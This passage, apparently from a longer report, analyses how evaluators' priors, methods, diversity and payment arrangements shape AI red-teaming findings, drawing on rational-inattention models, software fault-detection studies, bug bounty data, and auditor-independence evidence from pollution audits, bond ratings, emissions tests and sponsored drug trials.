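Che and Kartik's evaluator decides only how hard to search. A red-teamer with forty hours must also decide where to search, which depends on where they expect to find flaws. Someone who thinks a chatbot is most likely to leak private data may spend all forty hours testing for leaks and never ask it about pathogens. Two evaluators who work equally hard can therefore report quite different findings or duplicate each other's, depending on where they look.

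### Learning most about what seems likely

In *Optimally Biased Expertise*, Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022) study an agent who chooses what to learn and how much. To apply this to red-teaming, suppose an AI system is either sound or seriously flawed, and someone must release it or delay it. The developer and the evaluator each gain 1 from the right decision and nothing from the wrong one, and they differ only in their priors.

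The evaluator can choose any test, including one that almost never condemns a sound system but misses many flawed ones, or one that does the reverse. The evaluator bears the cost of the test, which is proportional to how much uncertainty the evaluator expects it to remove. Ilinov and colleagues measure uncertainty by entropy, which is one bit at even odds and about 0.47 bits when one of the two possibilities has a 90 per cent chance. Economists call this rational inattention, because the agent ignores whatever is not worth the cost of learning.

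Let µ be the evaluator's prior that the system is sound and λ the price of removing uncertainty, and write x for e^(1/λ). The evaluator then chooses a test that clears a sound system with probability

x(µx − (1 − µ)) / ((x² − 1)µ)

The same formula, with µ and 1 − µ swapped, gives the chance of catching a flawed system. The table uses x = 4 and a developer who thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the system is sound.

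| Evaluator's prior that the system is sound | Chance of clearing a sound system | Chance of catching a flawed one | Chance of a right decision, by the developer's prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95% | 44% | 80% |
| 60% | 89% | 67% | 82% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 30% | 44% | 95% | 60% |

The like-minded evaluator in the first row expects the system to be sound and makes sure it would recognise a sound one, but it misses more than half of the flawed ones. An evaluator who puts the chance of a sound system at 60 per cent is slightly less accurate on sound systems and catches far more flaws. The developer would consider the pessimist at 30 per cent worse than no evaluator, because it would expect to be right 70 per cent of the time by simply releasing the system.

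According to Ilinov and colleagues' Proposition 2, the best evaluator's prior odds are the square root of the developer's. If the developer's prior is 70 per cent, its odds are 2.33 to 1, so the evaluator's should be 1.53 to 1, or about 60 per cent. The best evaluator thus leans the same way as the developer but is less sure. This rule holds regardless of how much effort learning takes.

This advice differs from Che and Kartik's, which rests on the persuasion motive. In the table, the pessimist at 30 per cent is as sure as the developer, but of the opposite outcome. It removes no more uncertainty than the like-minded evaluator does, and only learns about the other possibility. Ilinov and colleagues conjecture that if Che and Kartik's adviser could choose what to learn, disagreement would lead it to gather different information rather than more. They do not prove this, but it is a serious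 reason to doubt the case for hiring a critic simply to get more search.

Their evaluator also makes the final decision, whereas a red-teamer usually only reports. In an extension, the evaluator sends a recommendation and the developer decides without seeing the evidence. The outcome can be the same, because the developer has good reason to follow the evaluator at 60 per cent. If that evaluator recommended delay, the developer would put the chance of a serious flaw at about 72 per cent. If the pessimist ran the test in the last row and recommended delay, the developer would put it at only 42 per cent and release anyway.

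In a second possible outcome of the extension, the developer ignores all recommendations and the evaluator, expecting this, learns nothing. The extension also assumes that decisions are either right or wrong. A developer who could set safeguards at any level would adjust each recommendation toward its own view. The square-root rule is also unsuitable as a hiring formula because the two errors are rarely equally bad in red-teaming.

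In this model, an evaluator who shares the developer's prior but somewhat prefers delay can make the same choices as one who thinks a flaw is more likely than the developer does. Someone who sees only the decisions therefore cannot tell whether belief or preference explains them. This equivalence fails for more general payoffs, but it is a reason to be cautious about inferring an evaluator's beliefs from its verdicts.

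The model also covers more than two possibilities. Suppose one of three areas contains a flaw, and the evaluator must name the area to repair. The developer gives the areas probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. If learning takes as much effort as before, an evaluator with these priors never names the third area, because checking it isn't worth the effort. The best evaluator for this developer has priors of about 47, 33 and 19 per cent and considers the third area. A like-minded evaluator may therefore ignore an area completely, and the developer wouldn't find that odd because it also thought the area unlikely to contain the flaw.

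### Two evaluators and two areas

Suppose two evaluators each have ten hours to search a system for a flaw that lies in one of two areas, say private data or dangerous chemistry. An evaluator who spends h hours in the right area has a 1 − exp(−0.2h) chance of finding it. Five hours give a 63 per cent chance and ten give 86 per cent, so the second five hours add much less than the first.

An evaluator who thinks the flaw is four times likelier to be in area 1 will move time there until another hour is worth the same in both areas:

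0.8 × exp(−0.2h₁) = 0.2 × exp(−0.2h₂)

With 10 hours in total, this gives about 8.5 hours to area 1 and 1.5 to area 2. The evaluator will find a flaw 82 per cent of the time in area 1 but only 26 per cent of the time in area 2.

The developer can add a second evaluator with the same prior, or one with the reverse prior, who thinks the flaw is four times as likely to be in area 2 as in area 1. It can also have two evaluators who share the first prior plan their 20 hours together. Wherever the flaw is, the pair's chance of missing it is the product of their individual chances, so only their total hours in each area matter.

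| Pair | Total hours (area 1 / area 2) | Flaw found if areas equally likely | If area 1 is four times likelier | If area 2 is four times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prior, no coordination | 16.9 / 3.1 | 71% | 86% | 56% |
| Mirror images, no coordination | 10 / 10 | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Same prior, coordinated | 13.5 / 6.5 | 83% | 89% | 77% |

If the flaw is equally likely to be in any area, replacing the second like-minded evaluator with one who holds the opposite beliefs about where it is raises the chance of finding it from 71 to 86 per cent. If the first evaluator's beliefs were right, the change doesn't lower the chance of finding the flaw. The new evaluator spends 8.5 hours where almost nobody had looked, instead of where the first evaluator had already searched hard.

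But the developer could get much of this benefit by telling the evaluators to divide the work. The coordinated pair does best when its shared prior is right, and it does far better than the uncoordinated pair even when that prior is badly wrong. Two undecided evaluators who each spent five hours per area would match the mirror images exactly. A different prior is therefore most valuable when evaluators work separately and nobody tells them what the others have covered, or when whoever plans the work has the same blind spot as the team.

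Both evaluators in the table are equally skilled, but a difference in skill can produce findings similar to those produced by a difference in belief. For example, a specialist might think the two areas equally likely to contain a flaw but find flaws at a rate of 0.3 an hour in area 1 and 0.1 in area 2. The specialist would divide the time almost evenly, at 5.2 and 4.8 hours, yet would find a flaw 79 per cent of the time in area 1 and 38 per cent in area 2. Judged by findings alone, the specialist would look much like the evaluator who thought area 1 more likely to contain a flaw.

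A log of hours would distinguish the believer from the specialist, and the two need different remedies. If the developer persuaded the believer that both areas were equally likely to contain a flaw, the believer would spend five hours on each and find a flaw 63 per cent of the time, whichever area it was in. This would not help the specialist, who already thinks the areas are equally likely and needs a colleague who knows about area 2.

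### When two searches miss the same flaw

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, give the general rule for combining two searches. For each flaw a system might contain, let A be the chance that the first evaluator misses it and B the chance that the second does. Averaging over the flaws gives

P(both miss) = mean(A) × mean(B) + cov(A, B)

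The covariance is positive if flaws that are hard for one evaluator to find also tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other.

If two kinds of flaw are equally common, an evaluator who misses 10 per cent of the first kind and 90 per cent of the second misses half on average. Two such evaluators together miss (0.01 + 0.81)/2, or 41 per cent, compared with 25 per cent if their misses were uncorrelated. The difference is the covariance of +0.16. An evaluator with the opposite weakness also misses half on average, but pairing one of each type reduces the share missed to 0.1 × 0.9, or 9 per cent, of either kind, and the covariance is −0.16.

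Two evaluators who use the same method tend to miss the same flaws, even if they never communicate. If the first misses a flaw, that suggests the flaw is hard to find, so the second will probably miss it too. Littlewood and colleagues prove that repeating a method leaves at least as many flaws as one would expect from independent searches, and exactly as many only if every flaw is equally hard to find. In automated red-teaming, a developer who runs the same attacking model ten times with the same instructions is repeating one method.

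They also show that if two applications of one method would do as well as two applications of another, one application of each does better than two of either. This can fail when one method is much worse than the other, so a developer should not hire an incompetent evaluator for the sake of variety. Suppose a strong evaluator misses two kinds of flaw 10 and 20 per cent of the time, while a weak one misses them 90 and 80 per cent of the time. The covariance of their miss rates is negative, yet together they miss 12.5 per cent of flaws on average, compared with 2.5 per cent for two strong evaluators.

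Counting flaws can also mislead, since some do far more damage than others. Two evaluators might each catch small flaws that the other misses, yet both miss the one that users will trigger every day. Littlewood and colleagues show that the same rule holds when each flaw is weighted by how often it would make the program fail.

Littlewood and colleagues illustrated the rule with an experiment on railway signalling. The experimenters recruited 88 computer science students, taught them the principles of signalling, and then trained half to check code by reading it and half to test programs by running them. After exclusions, 27 checkers and 36 testers remained. Each examined two simulated programs, and each program contained eight planted faults that either method could reveal.

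The table gives the percentage of faults missed. The students did not work in pairs, so the figures for pairs come from applying the rule to the miss rates for each fault.

| Search | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One tester | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One checker and one tester | 19.9% | 17.9% |

A mixed pair of one tester and one checker did best in both programs, although checkers were better than testers on average. In the second program, 94 per cent of testers but only 15 per cent of checkers missed one fault, while 81 per cent of checkers and 28 per cent of testers missed another. The covariance between the two groups' miss rates in that program was negative, and the mixed pair missed less than the 21.7 per cent expected from independent searches. In the first program the covariance was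 very slightly positive, and the mixed pair did about as well as independent searches would have.

The students had the same background and basic instruction, so the advantage of mixed pairs probably comes from the difference in method and the training that went with it. This supports hiring an evaluator who works differently. The experiment did not vary what the students believed about where faults would be, so it does not show whether an evaluator with the same methods and a different prior would add as much.

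### People who work apart can make the same mistakes

A developer might hope that evaluators who have never met will search differently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested a similar hope in software design. Engineers had proposed running several versions of a critical program and using the majority output, so that a version that failed would be overruled. This works best if versions written independently also fail independently.

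Knight and Leveson gave students at two universities, in Virginia and California, the same specification for a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, and told them not to discuss the work. Each of the 27 versions the students wrote had to pass 200 random test cases. The experimenters then ran every version on a million more cases and compared its output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

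Of the 27 versions, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 per cent of cases, and six of those never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as would be expected if the versions had failed independently (about 126, as implied by the paper's test statistic). On two cases, eight versions failed at once.

In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every fault shared by multiple program versions appeared in versions from both universities. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as the students with little experience.

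About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They also thought that testing might remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones, which would make the surviving faults more alike than the programmers' original mistakes.

The participants were writing programs, not searching them for flaws, but the result still bears on red-teaming because a mistaken idea about geometry that leads a programmer to introduce a fault could also lead a tester to overlook it. If an evaluator and a developer learned the same things at the same kind of institution, working for different employers will not make their mistakes different.

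Supporters of multi-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's *Modelling software design diversity* still found clear evidence that extra versions bring some gain in reliability over a single version, but no agreement on its size. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes renewed interest in the method now that language models make programs cheap to write. If one language model writes every version, there is an obvious risk that they will contain the same errors.

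### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

The overlap between two evaluators' findings gives a rough estimate of how many flaws remain after a search. Ecologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many of the next catch are marked.

Say one evaluator finds 20 flaws and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second evaluator found half of the flaws that the first had found. If the second also found half of all the flaws in the system, there must be about 30:

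20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together, the evaluators have found 25 different flaws, so about five remain. A small overlap would suggest that many more remain, since two people who keep finding different flaws have probably not found them all.

This reasoning requires the two searches to be independent. If the evaluators tend to miss the same flaws, the covariance rule implies that the estimate will be too low. Consider a system with 50 flaws of each of the two kinds in the earlier example. Two clones, who miss 10 per cent of the first kind and 90 per cent of the second, would each find about 50 flaws and have about 41 in common. The estimated total is 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61. Together they have found 59, so the developer would conclude that about two flaws remain, when there are 41.

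Two evaluators with opposite weaknesses would also find about 50 flaws each but have only nine in common. The estimated total would then be about 278, although only nine flaws remain unfound. The developer would worry far too much about a system that the pair had searched well. This error is safer than the clones' error, but it could lead the developer to replace the better team.

Evaluators are likely to share blind spots in red-teaming because they read the same published attacks. If two evaluators both start with last year's well-known tricks, they will find the same flaws early, and the overlap will make it seem that few flaws remain. The developer also has to decide when two transcripts show the same flaw. Counting two phrasings of one attack as separate flaws reduces the overlap and raises the estimated total number of flaws, while counting different failures as one flaw has the opposite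 effect. If the evaluators have similar training, it would be prudent for the developer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

### Newcomers and returning searchers in bug bounties

In a bug bounty programme, a company pays outsiders for each valid security flaw they report. Their records cover many people searching the same product, so these programmes provide some evidence on whether a new searcher is more useful than another week from an existing one.

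Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, analysed the rewards paid by 35 public programmes on HackerOne. The number of bugs found in a programme rose with the number of researchers to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers turned up about 2.1 times as many bugs.

Individual researchers stopped finding bugs much sooner. Within one programme, the frequency of a researcher's k-th find fell roughly as k to the power −1.85, so a tenth find was about 1.4 per cent as common as a first. Researchers who had stopped finding bugs in one product could often still find them in another. When Maillart and colleagues counted each researcher's finds across all the programmes, the exponent was −1.05, so a tenth find was about 9 per cent as common as a first.

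Maillart and colleagues take this as support for a theory that each researcher's skills and mindset suit some bugs and not others, so researchers find little more once they have found the bugs that suit them. They recommend that companies focus on recruiting people new to a programme rather than keeping those who have already done well. They also criticise an Uber scheme that used the company's bounty programme to select people for longer-term work, arguing that a company that treats researchers as interchangeable will lose the benefit of variety.

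The evidence for this advice is indirect, as the study did not compare newcomers with returning searchers on the same product at the same time. Researchers may leave a programme because another has become more attractive, even though they might still have found more bugs in the first. Average cumulative rewards within a programme did not rise fast enough to offset the falling chance of another find, and the launch of new programmes drew reports away from existing ones.

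The correlation between the number of researchers and the number of bugs is also weaker evidence than it looks. The data come from rewards, so they seem to leave out people who searched and found nothing. If every researcher counted has found at least one bug, the number of bugs will rise with the number of researchers. Large and popular products may also attract more researchers and contain more bugs.

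These records also don't show whether belief or skill limited what a researcher found. A researcher who finds three bugs in a payment page and then stops may know only about payment pages, or may have assumed that the rest of the site was safe. If the company can recruit someone new cheaply, the practical advice is the same either way. The advice differs if newcomers need months to learn the system, because the company could instead ask a researcher who had assumed the rest was safe to look there.

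### Red-teamers with different backgrounds

AI red teams seem to draw on a narrow range of expertise. None of the 22 participants in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reported working with experts from outside computer science specifically on red-teaming language models. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), citing earlier work, reports that most employees who do red-teaming have limited knowledge of language, culture, history, law or ethics, and that most testing is in English.

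Language is one example of how such gaps can affect a search. One participant in the 2026 study described a system that is safe when a question comes in one language but not when the attacker writes each phrase in a different one. An evaluator who speaks only English may never think of this attack. One who does still needs to know the languages, or have a good translation tool, to carry it out and judge the answer. Hiring a multilingual evaluator removes both obstacles, the first of which is a matter of belief and the second a matter of skill.

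Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, studied red-teamers who had themselves suffered from the prejudice they were looking for. The 20 participants were students or graduates of regional universities in South Korea. Many Koreans regard such people as inferior to graduates of prestigious universities in Seoul. Each participant took part in a session of 120 to 150 minutes and tried to make language models produce stereotypes about people like themselves.

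Participants turned their own experiences of discrimination into attacks on the models. This is good evidence that background can affect where people look, since someone who has heard a particular insult at a job interview has an obvious scenario to try. But the study had no comparison group of graduates from Seoul, so it does not show that the participants found flaws others would have missed. The work also caused participants stress and negative thoughts about their own group, which a developer would have to weigh before asking people to do it regularly.

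Kim and colleagues cite two earlier comparisons between groups of evaluators. In one, medical professionals who joined red-teaming of healthcare systems identified serious clinical risks that technical teams had overlooked. Their skill is the most natural explanation, though they may also have expected errors where the technical teams did not. In the other, members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversation as more harmful than outsiders did.

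Everyone in that second comparison judged the same text, so the result concerns how people recognize a flaw, and a difference in where they searched cannot explain it. The group members may have noticed an insult that outsiders did not understand, which would be a difference in skill. Or both may have understood it and disagreed about how much it mattered, which would be a difference in preference.

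To isolate the effect of belief, an experimenter could take evaluators with the same training and randomly give half of them a briefing that points to private data as the likely weakness, and the other half one that points to dangerous chemistry. Both groups would search a system with flaws planted in both areas and log their hours. If the groups found different flaws, the briefings would be the reason. The experiment on instructions by Feffer, Qian and colleagues came fairly close to this with a machine as the attacker, but it measured how often attacks succeeded, not whether two sets of instructions led the attacker to different flaws.

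## What happens to findings when the audited party chooses and pays the auditor

In the models so far, the evaluator's pay has not depended on the answer. Outside auditors in other industries usually work for the company they audit. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote that the audited party hired its auditor directly in every audit market they knew of. Economists have measured how much this arrangement changes the findings, using records of paid testing from factories, bond issuers, car owners and drug makers, which are much longer than those from AI developers.

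### Why reports lean towards the client

The case against this arrangement has three premises. The client picks the auditor. An auditor that gives an unfavourable report loses future business from that client and from others who hear about it. Readers of a favourable report cannot tell whether the client is clean or the auditor is lenient. An auditor that shades its reports in the client's favour therefore wins more work and seldom suffers for it, so reports will tend to make clients look better than they are.

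The third premise does not always hold in red-teaming. When a developer hires an evaluator to find flaws for its own engineers to fix, the developer is both the client and the reader, and a lenient report would only waste its money. The argument applies when the report goes to a regulator, a customer or the public, or when the staff who commission the red-teaming mainly want approval for a release.

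Economists call it auditor shopping when a client looks for a favourable report. This can bias published findings even if every auditor is honest. Suppose several evaluators estimate a system's danger, each with a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A developer that sees all the drafts and publishes the mildest will on average understate the danger by 0.56 if it hires two evaluators, 0.85 with three and 1.16 with five. A developer can get a similar result by hiring one evaluator known for its optimism. That evaluator would write the same report whoever paid, so having someone else pay would not remove the bias if the developer still chose the evaluator.

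### The reply that reputation keeps auditors honest

Defenders of the arrangement reply that an auditor's main asset is its reputation, because its reports become worthless to clients if lenders and regulators stop believing it. Duflo and colleagues cite some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy charged higher prices even in the corrupt market they studied. Scholl, a policy analyst, notes in the opinion piece *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that Arthur Andersen lost its customers after approving the accounts of Enron, the energy company.

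Whether this is enough depends on how likely exposure is and how much it would cost the auditor. In a hypothetical example, an unfavourable report would lose the auditor a contract worth 100, while being exposed as lenient would cost it 1,000. Honest reporting is then more profitable if the chance of exposure is above 10 per cent. If exposure would come ten years later and the auditor discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, the 1,000 loss is worth about 386 today, and honest reporting is more profitable only if the chance of exposure is above 26 per cent.

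According to Scholl, delayed penalties were part of the problem with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that did not get the top rating could go to a more compliant agency. An agency that refused to give it would have lost market share at once, while the penalties for bad ratings were about a decade away.

Reputation also fails to keep auditors honest if they lose little when their bad work is exposed. Scholl cites the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, who paid a fine of just $745,000. He adds that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. Lenders and shareholders bear much of the cost of bad accounts.

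The reply also depends on auditors wanting a good reputation with the people who read their reports. But clients choose the auditor, and they may value a reputation for leniency. Scholl expects some AI buyers would even prefer a developer whose verifier asks for very little, because they would take this as a sign that the developer concentrates on features. Duflo and colleagues think reputation works better in markets with few auditors, but they note that recent American history gives little reason to rely on it without a regulator.

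### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested the argument in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who measures pollutants in the plant's air and water in each of three seasons. The plant hires and pays the auditor. The state's High Court had added safeguards, including a three-year limit on auditing the same plant and the threat of losing a licence for filing false reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

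The sample was all 473 plants that were subject to these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 2009 and 2010, 240 of them continued to hire their own auditors. For the other 233, which the researchers had picked at random, the rules changed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool of research money paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
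- Technical staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 per cent of the readings. They came unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. The auditors knew that this could happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the more accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

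Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also back-checked some of the plants that hired their own auditors. They did not warn those auditors, and the results did not affect anyone's pay. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with a second team's findings under both sets of rules.

The difference was easiest to see for suspended particles, a common air pollutant. At plants that hired their own auditors, the auditors reported 7 per cent of readings above the legal limit, while back-checkers found 59 per cent above it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously, with 73 per cent falling between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 per cent of the back-checks.

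The table gives the results for all pollutants together, as the researchers' regressions imply them.

| | Plant hires its auditor | Researchers assign the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, by back-check | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, by the auditor's report | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Difference (falsely reported as within the limit) | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

Auditors hired by the plants falsely reported compliance for about 29 per cent of readings, and the new rules cut that share by about 80 per cent. Regulators could therefore rely more on a favourable report. If no auditor ever reported a lawful reading as a violation, about 66 per cent of the readings reported as lawful were in fact lawful under the old rules, and 92 per cent under the new ones.

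An independent survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. The plants that had polluted most made nearly all of the reduction. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. The regulator's records suggest that accurate reports changed the behaviour of plants that risked severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a plant was less than 50 per cent over the limit, but in more than 70 per cent where a plant exceeded it tenfold. The size of the average reduction is less certain, because a few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it.

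### The same auditors gave different reports

Some audit firms, nine in the first year and 15 in the second, worked under both sets of rules at once, so the researchers could compare each firm with itself. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when the researchers had assigned them to a plant than when the plant had hired them. Across all auditors, the difference was 15 points.

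This comparison is between reports by the same firm, so it rules out the explanation that the new rules attracted more honest or more skilled firms. It also rules out a general belief about how dirty Gujarat's factories are, because the firm would have held the same belief at every plant. The firm's interests were different in the two groups, and its reports differed accordingly. Few studies of auditors separate interest from skill and belief so well.

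The evidence is somewhat weaker when the audit firms' reports are compared with the back-checks. Auditors understated pollution by about 0.30 standard deviations when the plants hired them. The new rules reduced this by 0.21 standard deviations across all auditors and by 0.15 within the same audit firms. The 0.15 estimate is based on fewer readings, and one that large could arise by chance about one time in eight even if the rules had no effect.

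### When the auditor does not search at all

The fees suggest that auditors often did not measure the pollution, rather than measuring it and then reporting a lower number. Plants that hired their own auditors reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees. Most of the plants were textile plants, where the researchers estimated that a proper audit would cost about 40,000 rupees. Before the experiment, auditors and plants had told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees.

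The readings support the same conclusion. Back-checkers found more very clean plants and more dirty plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who had measured a very clean plant and wanted to please the client would have reported the low figure. Instead, auditors appear to have written down a number just under the limit for clean and dirty plants alike, which is cheaper than collecting a sample and sending it to a laboratory.

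Market pressure explains how this could happen. If a plant only needs a favourable report, auditors who skip the measurements can undercut one who measures carefully. In the four-step chain from the start, the client's control therefore reduces effort as well as disclosure. A developer that accepts the lowest of several bids for a clean report could end up with an evaluator who hardly searched. A rule requiring all findings to be published would not help, because there would be none to publish.

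### Which part of the reform worked

We cannot isolate the effects of assignment, the flat fee from the pool and the back-checks from this experiment. Every plant under the new rules received all three, and the researchers had too few plants to test each one alone.

They argue that the parts depend on one another. If auditors were paid more but not checked, they could keep the extra money and continue as before. If they were checked but not assigned, those who hoped to be rehired would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. If they were assigned but paid the old price, the fee would not cover the cost of measuring. This reasoning is plausible, but it does not come from the randomisation.

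The researchers have some indirect evidence about two of the parts. Pollution levels in the assigned auditors' reports fell during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations just as accuracy pay began. Reports on the other plants showed no such jump. The researchers take this as a sign that the pay itself had an effect, though something else could have changed at the same time. They also found tentative evidence that recently back-checked auditors became more accurate at plants where they had not previously expected a back-check.

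A regulator that wanted the same results for AI would therefore have to copy all the changes Duflo and colleagues tested, or guess whether only some of them would be enough. Paying the evaluator with public money while the developer still chose the evaluator would be a different reform from the one they tested. They also warned that their two-year study may have been too short for auditors and back-checkers to start colluding.

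### Bond ratings before and after issuers began to pay

A change in who paid American credit rating agencies comes closer to isolating the effect of payment. In the early 1970s, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) rated many of the same corporate bonds. Moody's had begun charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, while S&P charged investors until July 1974, when it also switched to charging issuers.

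Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before S&P switched to charging issuers, but the difference disappeared afterwards. A general improvement in the bonds could not have closed the gap, because it would have raised both agencies' ratings.

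After the change of payer, S&P's ratings rose by about 20 per cent of a rating category on average. This reduced the interest on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points, or $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. The rise was apparently limited to bonds with a greater potential conflict of interest, where the issuer probably paid a higher fee or had more to gain from a better rating.

The study measures S&P's leniency relative to Moody's, which issuers were already paying, so it does not establish which level of ratings was right. S&P could have been too harsh before 1974, but it would be odd for it to correct that only where issuers had the most to gain.

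Charging investors does not remove the conflict either. Fazeli's *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (2020) found that Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, tends to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors want high yields but face rules that make poorly rated bonds expensive to hold, and a better rating lets them avoid that expense. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that ratings favor the paying client's position, and that sophisticated investors in the rated company can counteract this.

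The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, goes further and argues that ratings paid for by issuers give a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the ratings were worthless, but it concerns only their order, which would be the same if an agency had rated every security two grades too high.

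The investor studies suggest looking at what the payer wants from red-teaming. An insurer paying for an evaluation may want alarming findings to justify a higher premium, and a customer who has already built a product on the model may want reassuring ones.

### Emissions tests and competition between garages

In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet emissions rules. The state fixes the price at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, and car owners choose the garage. A garage earns little from the test compared with later repairs, so it has a reason to keep owners happy. Owners whose cars had failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

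Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million car tests by 11,423 garages and other testing stations from 2007 to 2010. They counted each garage's competitors within 0.2 miles and compared pass rates, allowing for the car's make, model, age, mileage and neighbourhood.

| Group | Change in pass rate for each extra competitor (percentage points) |
|---|---|
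| All garages | 0.09 |
| Established garages | 0.07 |
| Garages in their first year | 0.29 |
| Cars up to model year 2000 | 0.25 |
| Cars from model year 2001 | 0.00 |
| Luxury cars | −0.06, not clearly different from zero |

The overall effect is small in absolute terms, but only about 7 per cent of cars fail, so each extra competitor lets through roughly one in every 100 cars that should fail.

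Bennett and colleagues did not retest any cars, so they had to infer leniency from the pattern of pass rates. Competition did not raise pass rates at fleet garages, which test only their own organisation's vehicles and have no customers to lose. It also had little effect on results for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages. The effect disappeared for cars from 2001 onwards, for which the rules make it harder to pass a faulty car by clearing its computer's stored codes. Better cars or more skilful mechanics in busy areas would not easily explain all of these differences.

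Competition accounts for only part of the leniency. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier studies from California, Mexico and New York, which estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20 to 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its emissions standards, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

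The garage results add to those from Gujarat by showing that a flat fee does not stop auditor shopping if the client can go elsewhere. The garages worked for a fixed price, yet pass rates still rose with competition. State monitoring did not prevent the leniency either, though there might have been more without it. In 2010, the state conducted nearly 7,000 open and covert audits, with at least one at every garage, and revoked 66 licences.

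### Drug trials paid for by the manufacturer

Drug and medical device companies often pay for clinical trials of their own products. Cochrane's 2017 review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined evidence from 75 papers that compared these trials with others. Company-sponsored trials were 27 per cent more likely to report that the product worked and 34 per cent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

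Standard measures of trial quality did not explain this. Sponsored trials were no worse at randomizing patients or following them up, and they more often reported satisfactory blinding. But their conclusions agreed with their results less often. An evaluator might similarly publish accurate transcripts with a summary that understates what they show.

Red-teaming is a search for harm, so the most relevant question is whether sponsors' trials report fewer side effects. The review had too little data to settle this. Only four papers supplied usable figures, and their combined estimate was compatible with anything from a large effect in the sponsor's favour to a moderate one against it.

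The comparison also has a weakness, because companies may pay for trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work, in which case better results would not indicate bias. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addresses this by comparing trials that tested the same antidepressants and antipsychotics against the same alternatives but had different funders. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded only by Wyeth, and in one of the three with other funding.

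Across all the drugs, reported efficacy was 49 per cent higher when the manufacturer had sponsored the trial. A sponsored drug was 73 per cent more likely to be the most effective drug in its trial. Dose, trial length and patient characteristics explained very little of the difference. Most of it arose because trials in which the manufacturer's drug did well were more likely to be published. When Oostrom included unpublished trials, the difference shrank.

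The scientists who ran these trials may therefore have done honest work, while sponsors still distorted what doctors read by controlling what was published. The advantage was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance. Other practices changed in those years too, so registration may not fully explain the difference. *P-hacking in Clinical Trials and How Incentives Shape the Distribution of Results*, by Adda, Decker and Ottaviani, examined late-stage drug trials in an American public registry and detected no bunching of results that would suggest researchers had adjusted borderline findings. This fits with Oostrom's conclusion that the main problem was unpublished trials.

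### How closely these settings resemble red-teaming

| Setting | What the client controlled | How someone could check the finding |
|---|---|---|
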